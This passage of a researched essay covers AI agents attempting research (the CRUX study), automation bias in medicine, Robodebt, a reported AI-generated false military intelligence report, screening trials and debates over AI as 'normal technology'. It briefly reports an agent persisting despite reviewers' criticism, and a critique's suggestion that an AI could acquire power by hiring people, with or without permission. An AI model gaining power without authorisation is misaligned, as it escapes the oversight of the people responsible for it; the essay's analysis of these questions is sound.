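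The agent's most revealing failure was its response to criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had instructed it to get feedback from AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. This feedback was enough to show that the project was going badly, but the agent carried on and added caveats to its existing findings.

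The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so it isn't clear how well they would have done. But the graders' preferences cannot explain a paper that is over the length limit, or conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. The researchers also repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

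The age of the models is now a bigger problem for anyone citing the study. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are several releases old, and success on the Remote Labor Index roughly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 alone. Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. On 10 November, Kapoor and colleagues still described the repeat runs as planned and cited the August results as the latest evidence.

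### Why checkable tasks come first

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Simple arithmetic explains much of it. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on only one attempt in a thousand. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^k$$

which is more than 99% for 5,000 attempts. A proof checker can pick out the valid one while everybody is asleep. If the model were writing research papers instead, somebody would have to read all 5,000. Automatic checking makes training on correct answers cheap too.

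Marcus makes a similar point about the Riemann proof. It depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable resource. He predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right.

Easy checking can be only part of the explanation. The CRUX agent had reviewers that spotted its mistakes, but it lacked the judgement to abandon a weak idea and think of a better one. Alpöge supplied that kind of judgement in the Riemann project by choosing which ideas to combine and where to try them. AI agents do much better on a long project when somebody has already settled the goal. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier CRUX experiment in which an agent built a simple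 iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed help once, after losing track of where it had put some login details.

The boundary between the two kinds of task is also moving. No program can check whether a client will like an animation, yet the score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. These projects come with a brief, so they fall between proving a given theorem and deciding what is worth researching.

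### What would change people's minds

Everyone in the dispute can fit these results into their own view, though some can do so more easily than others. AI's success at mathematics barely weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which is mostly about conversation and changing circumstances. Freelance work, which they don't discuss, should be a bigger problem for their argument because clients' wishes are neither explicit nor fixed.

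Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an astonishing feat that didn't generalise. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and complete freelance projects. Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a human mathematician. That reasoning would also imply that Alpöge lacks general intelligence, since he needed Claude. The failures on other tasks are a much better reason than either argument to think that AGI has not arrived.

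Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium may not be deadly yet, but the same process could soon produce something that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. Much of AI research fits that description, since a program can measure how fast a model trains or how well it scores. But choosing a research question and recognising a dead end don't fit it, and the CRUX agents failed at both. Williams thinks AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

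A larger version of the CRUX study could settle more of this debate than another AI proof of a famous theorem would. Researchers could give the strongest current models and human teams the same several dozen unpublished questions from different fields and the same amount of time, then have reviewers judge the papers without knowing which were written by AI. If reviewers accepted the AI papers as often as the human ones, Marcus could no longer attribute AI's successes to formal checking. Kapoor and colleagues would have to drop their claim of a growing chasm, though they could still hold that institutions will slow AI's effects. Landgrebe and Smith would probably ask for a test closer to ordinary life, such as months of negotiation with people who keep changing their minds. But an AI that kept passing the constantly renewed tests they favour would count against their view by their own standard.

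Repeated failure would be just as informative. If reviewers kept rejecting papers by Fable 5.2 and its successors for the same reasons, while those models proved increasingly hard theorems, people who expect AI to take over its own development would have to explain how it could run a research programme without being able to judge when to abandon an idea.

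## The danger of trusting machines beyond their competence

People can easily misjudge a system that can prove famous theorems but can't tell when to abandon a weak idea. In his 2015 essay for Edge, Dennett wrote that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

### Dennett's argument

Dennett had no objection to machines that do a job better than people. He thought it foolish to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable. If a diagnostic system proved better than human experts, he wrote, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, whether or not it could think. He saw nothing wrong with handing over mental drudgery as long as people don't delude themselves about the machines or let their own skills wither.

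He doubted that people would meet those two conditions. His worry has four steps:

1. A machine produces fluent or impressive results, and people assume that it understands what it is doing.
2. They therefore delegate more to it, including tasks it was never designed for.
3. They get less practice at those tasks, and their own skills fade.
4. Eventually they can't tell when the machine is wrong, and can't manage without it.

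Dennett called the process insidious because each step makes sense on its own. Later writers extended this idea into warnings that humans could gradually lose influence.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that people understand a sentence by working out what the writer must have been trying to convey, rather than from its words alone. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so by reflex even when a machine produced it. This is called the ELIZA effect, after the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, and Weizenbaum was shocked that people who could have known this still confided in it.

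### Weizenbaum, Bundy, Vallor and Bender

Weizenbaum, who became a lifelong critic of AI, drew a firmer line than Dennett. In a passage from 1976 that Bender quotes, he accepted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, if only in the sense that they can flip coins. But he thought computers had no wisdom, and that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Better test scores would not refute him, because his claim is about which decisions people should hand over. It is hard to say which tasks demand wisdom. Choosing a cancer treatment probably does, yet Dennett would want the doctor to follow the machine if its choices saved more lives.

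The AI researcher Alan Bundy shares Dennett's view that talk of superintelligence is a distraction. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he argues that the threat comes from machines that are "too dumb". People see a program beat everyone at Go and assume it must be clever in other ways, as a human champion would be. Bundy thinks such mistakes endanger individuals, for example when a diagnostic system meets a disease it doesn't cover. He thinks they would threaten humanity as a whole only if somebody put a machine in charge of weapons of mass destruction. He says designers should build systems that recognise when a task is beyond them and warn the user.

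Each of Bundy's example systems could do only one thing, and he expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems. Current language models are much broader, but they perform unevenly, so his point still applies. People may be even more tempted to trust them beyond their competence, because a chatbot will answer almost any question, whereas nobody would ask a Go program to interpret a ship's cargo list.

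In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She describes asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In a later passage, reproduced by Naavi, she notes that Britain's wartime Colossus computer already beat people at codebreaking. She argues that beating people at a vast array of tasks would make a machine more than human only if a person were nothing but a versatile "task-completion machine".

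Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" because of what it encourages people to believe. An official who thinks of a system as superhuman may defer to it on questions of fairness or mercy, which nobody tested it on. Her objection doesn't count against forecasts that machines will outperform people, since those forecasts are about tasks. She also agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in defence systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous.

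Bender denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. She says it has been a marketing term since it was coined for a 1956 research project whose organisers needed a label that would appeal to a funder. She argues that grouping protein predictors, face matchers and chatbots under one name lets companies use one system's credibility to bolster another's. She describes all of these as separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of a face matcher, but it poorly describes a model that writes software, proves theorems and completes freelance projects.

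The main disagreement is whether making machines competent would solve the problem. For Bundy it mostly would, and for Dennett it would leave only the danger of dependence. Weizenbaum, Vallor and Bender would object to some uses of even a machine that never made a mistake.

### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced the bias to limited attention and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when mentally overloaded.

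In the largest recent experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people logic puzzles on which the intuitive answer tends to be wrong (*Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026). Participants could consult an AI, and the researchers secretly randomised whether it was right. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with a correct AI than with no AI, and 15 points lower with an incorrect one. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted 93% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

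If the two effects stayed the same at other error rates, an AI that was right with probability p would help on average whenever

$$25p > 15(1-p)$$

which is true for any p above 37.5%. People could therefore score better overall with an AI that was wrong more often than right, which helps explain why deferring to it feels reasonable. The average gain would hide all the questions they would have answered correctly by themselves.

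Incentives raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw cautions that structured puzzles don't fully represent how people use AI elsewhere.

Professionals also trust machines too much. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work, because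 real products make far fewer errors and no patient's health was at stake.

Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

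Developers often suggest that an AI should cite its sources so users can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

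Doctors were more likely to give up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the citations supported the AI, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support.

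In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same bad advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. Part of what looks like misplaced faith in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

People can also trust machines too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now very old, but the pattern has partly persisted. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat AI alone. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad will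 accept some of the AI's errors and reject some of its correct answers.

### Whether skills fade

The evidence for the third step of Dennett's argument is thinner and comes mostly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

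In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and their performance afterwards was not measurably different from at the start.

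The Norwegian result doesn't disprove the Polish one, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients while they examined others without it, which may have affected their vigilance more than their skill. Neither study lasted long enough to test Dennett's real concern, which is about people who never learn a skill because a machine has always done the job.

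### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a machine doesn't have to seem intelligent to be given too much authority. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's fortnightly income, but the tax office's records gave yearly income. When people didn't supply details, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

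Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that an unemployed person receives $500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. They then lose their job and correctly receive $500 in each of the other 13.

Their income for the year is $26,000. Averaging turns this into $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. At $1,000 a fortnight they would have been entitled to only

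$$500 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 50$$

dollars, so the system concludes that the government overpaid them by $450, thirteen times over. It demands $5,850 from someone who owes nothing.

Robodebt's income averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. Before Robodebt, staff could get payslips from employers when records didn't match. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

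Bender's account of responsibility fits this case better than Dennett's argument, whose first step played no part because nobody thinks a program needs understanding to divide by 26. Bender cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's reasons why computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable: many people build, buy and use a system, software licences deny liability, people treat bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. A more sophisticated program could have calculated the debts correctly, but officials would still have needed to decide who had to prove a debt and who would be responsible for a false one.

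### The sepsis predictor

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent had evaluated it. It was meant to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis.

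Those rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms. It scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a test separates sick from healthy patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The doctors and nurses using the sepsis model could recognise sepsis themselves, so lost skill was not the problem. They saw alerts for one patient at a time. A false alarm looked like an understandable precaution, and a missed case produced no alert, so nobody at the bedside could see how often the model failed. Bundy's proposal that a system should warn users when it is beyond its competence wouldn't have helped unless the model could detect that it was performing badly. Finding the failures took an outside study that compared thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients.

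### A false intelligence report

In September 2026, CNN reported a much more dangerous failure in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated through the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

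*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an account from CNN's sources in which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo incorrectly. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying evidence and called the operation off. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

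*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. If the account is accurate, it is close to the case Dennett had in mind. The chatbot had no formal authority to give orders, but it gained influence because the second use of AI put its guess into a format that officers associate with human analysis. Readers can usually assume that somebody had to understand the evidence to write a report, but that assumption failed here.

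A person also prevented the boarding, which is some evidence that human checks work. But the check came late, and CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### The Swedish mammography trial

AI can also improve a high-stakes decision. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared.

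In the trial, the AI scored each breast screening examination from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that means 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of the 200 needed for double reading, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

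Unlike the failures, this deployment gave the AI a narrow task on the same kind of image every time, and a radiologist could check a mark by looking at that part of the picture. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. That would also explain why the ship's cargo was such a poor question for a chatbot.

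The AI's authority was also limited to reducing the number of radiologists who read an examination from two to one, never to none. The researchers checked for errors that went unnoticed at the time by counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, but the count would probably have revealed a tool as poor as the sepsis predictor.

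The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so they couldn't defer to the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI detected cancer at least about as well as two radiologists in that trial, and that AI alone also met the trial's standard. The result for AI alone is a reason not to assume that the human reader was the essential safeguard. The paper advises against averaging the trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

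Automation bias persists even in a good deployment. In a small eye-tracking study, also covered by Sánchez, ten British screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers when working alone, but only 39% when assisted by an AI that had missed them. The Swedish arrangement can still find more cancers overall because the AI helps to find far more than it misses. Nobody yet knows how the arrangement affects deaths from breast cancer, which the trial didn't measure.

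### If machines become competent

Dennett's word "clueless" fitted the systems of 2015 better than it fits those of December 2026. One objection to his argument is that it weakens as machines improve, because fewer of the decisions people delegate will be beyond them. A randomised trial of AI in lung pathology supports this objection. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that pathologists did worse by adopting its error in 12, or about one in 440 of all observations.

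The usual reply is that people check a reliable machine less. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical AI, notes that high accuracy can make it more likely that the remaining errors will pass unnoticed. How far this reply goes depends on simple arithmetic. If e is the machine's error rate and u is the share of its errors that people fail to catch, then the share of decisions that end in an uncaught error is

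$$e \times u$$

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its users miss 30% of the errors. Then 3% of decisions go wrong. If the error rate falls to 1% and users become so complacent that they miss 90% of the errors, only 0.9% go wrong. Users can't miss more than 100% of the errors, so a machine with an error rate below 3% must do better than the original one, even if nobody checks it. If the machine is used for the same decisions, complacency can offset much of the gain from a lower error rate, but a large enough improvement will still mean fewer wrong decisions.

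But people usually give a more reliable machine more decisions to make, though often slowly. If they gave the improved machine 1,000 decisions for every 100 the machine handled before, the number of uncaught errors would rise from 3 to 9. Even this needn't be worse overall, because people used to make the other 900 decisions. If they got 5% of those wrong, they made 45 errors.

So the reply is strongest where counting errors is misleading. A count doesn't show whether a machine's errors are connected. Nine unrelated mistakes by nine officials are easier to absorb than a single faulty rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people, and Robodebt's errors all came from one rule. Some errors are also far worse than others, so an error rate that would be excellent for reading mammograms could be intolerable in missile defence. Bundy describes missile-warning systems that mistook a moonrise and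 a flock of geese for an attack, and people who recognised the false alarms in time. He was among the computer scientists who opposed the American "Star Wars" plan of 1983, which would have required lasers in space to fire at Soviet missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene. They argued that a false alarm could start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent.

A machine also has to be competent at the particular task it is given. A model's record in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it can interpret a ship's manifest, and someone who trusts it with the manifest because it is good at mathematics is making the mistake that Bundy described with Go. The remedy is to test the machine on its intended job, together with the people who will use it, and to keep counting its errors afterwards.

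## Why institutions may set the pace of AI's effects

Institutions need time to test an AI system on its intended job, retrain the people who use it and decide who answers for its mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such work, more than progress in the laboratory, will determine how fast AI changes the world. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, including ones as important as electricity and the internet. They think its largest economic and social effects will take decades.

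### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which a product spreads and people change their work, rules and habits around it. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, uses legal research as an example. The table extends his example and adds the measures and obstacles that Narayanan listed in a talk at the World Bank.

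| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A company builds a legal research tool with it | Studies of how much the tool helps | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | A lawyer starts using the tool | Surveys | People need time to learn |
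| Diffusion | Law firms reorganise their work around it | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as a historical example. Owners first used electric motors to turn the same long drive shafts that steam engines had turned, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades.

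He also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. Developers have already used most of what a model can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, and it can only do a job where people let it. A company that makes self-driving cars, for example, needs cars on the road to gather experience, but can't put many on the road until they are safe. This argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where developers can generate practice problems and have a computer check the answers.

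Radiology shows that predictions about AI's capabilities can be a poor guide to what happens to a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, yet employs 55% more radiologists. Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have found a particular skill where radiologists still beat AI that would explain the growth, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

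### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about how intelligent AI will become. They argue that its effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their ancestors 10,000 years ago, but can cross an ocean in hours because they have better tools and more knowledge. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly writes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

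*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, argues that powerful people make up for their own limits by hiring clever people, and that an AI could also hire people and other AIs. This is a plausible way to turn intelligence into power, but hiring takes money and the authority to make contracts, which the AI would first have to get from someone, with or without permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence isn't well defined across species and can't be measured on a single scale, so a chart that runs from mouse to human to machine makes no sense. They add that, because people use AI as a tool, the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

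The 2026 critique objects that this makes their conclusion true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. By about 2013, according to the critique, the human partner had become useless. If the person always defers to the computer, the team's success is not evidence of the person's intelligence.

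A more careful definition can avoid both of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts to the technology of 2010, so the comparison excludes abilities people gain by using the machine. They also specify what the machine has to do, so their definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence for every species. The idea of such a machine is coherent, even though one may never exist.

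Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation matters most. But they think few real-world tasks are like that, and argue that in many others skilled people are already close to the limit imposed by chance and missing information. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made people perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they didn't mean biological limits, since forecasters improve with training, better polls and computers. The critique's best counterexample is protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40% to about 90%. Before AlphaFold, experts may have seemed close to a natural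 limit there too.

Their point about power doesn't depend on any of this. A superintelligence could exist and still need a regulator's approval to sell a drug.

### How the view changed by November 2026

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to correct readers who thought they were sceptical about AI's progress. Interest in their earlier essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. Their thesis was that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept improving fast, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it.

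They were more dismissive of recursive self-improvement. They wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway, because a system can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve it.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were treating recursive self-improvement as a research priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a nonprofit laboratory called STABL, whose first question is how to measure progress towards it. They still doubt that AI can run its own research, but plan regular tests like the CRUX study to get early warning. They now expect rapid gains in capability, and describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They criticise people who want to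 preserve existing arrangements for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Others reply only that clinical trials, which take years, are the real obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct, but that the next step is to ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some testing in computer simulations.

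### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent discovering a promising molecule and seven spent testing it and getting it approved. These figures are illustrative, and real drugs vary. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by

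$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As s grows without limit, S approaches 1/(1 − p). With p at 30%, making discovery ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1.37, and making it infinitely fast gives 1.43. A much more intelligent AI would therefore add almost nothing beyond the first tenfold improvement. If regulators and drug companies also halved the seven years of trials, development would be nearly three times as fast as it was originally.

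The conclusion is very sensitive to p. If AI could speed up 90% of a process, the whole process could become at most 10 times faster, and at 99% the limit would be 100 times. People who expect rapid change can accept the formula and argue that AI will take over almost every step.

The formula also covers only how long one drug takes, not how many drugs succeed or how good they are. If AI picked better candidates and raised the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from, say, one in ten to two in ten, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would still take at least seven years.

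### How much people use AI

Survey estimates of how widely AI is used vary greatly depending on what they measure. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they used generative AI, at work or privately, in May 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

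Businesses are further behind. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large companies were more likely to use AI than small ones. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. According to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune, about a quarter of American businesses were using AI by December 2026, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

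Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn much from the number of AI users without knowing how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user, and so does someone who works with one all day. Use has clearly grown since then, but there is still a large gap between trying AI and relying on it. Gallup found that fewer than a third of the employees who use AI do so every day.

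### What faster coding produced

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

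The gains shrank at each stage. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, or saved sets of related changes. They submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, or proposed changes for others to review, and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. But they put out only 1.3 times as many releases, the versions that users can install.

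The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or people needed more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by a shortage of human effort at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A more general version of the bottleneck formula shows how restrictive this is:

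$$S = \left[(1-p) + p\,s^{-r}\right]^{-1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sigma} - 1$$

Here σ is the elasticity, and p is the weight of AI's contribution. In the drug example, σ = 0.5, so r = 1. At σ = 0.25, r = 3. Suppose that AI's output and human effort have equal weight at one stage of production. With σ = 0.25, doubling AI's output raises the stage's total by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises the total by only 26%. In the drug formula, with the same weights, the limit would be 100%.

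Some of the shrinkage may not come from a bottleneck. AI can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines probably doesn't mean 17 times as much useful work. A single release can also contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of one software company, which sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study used 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

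Little changed on the date of the announcement, and the company approached its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and pull requests got larger. The gains were greatest in recently created parts of the codebase and almost absent in the oldest, much as electric motors did little for factories built around steam.

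The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of the code than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, although a flaw can go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on the tools. He and colleagues therefore regard the gain as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

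### More hypotheses than scientists can test

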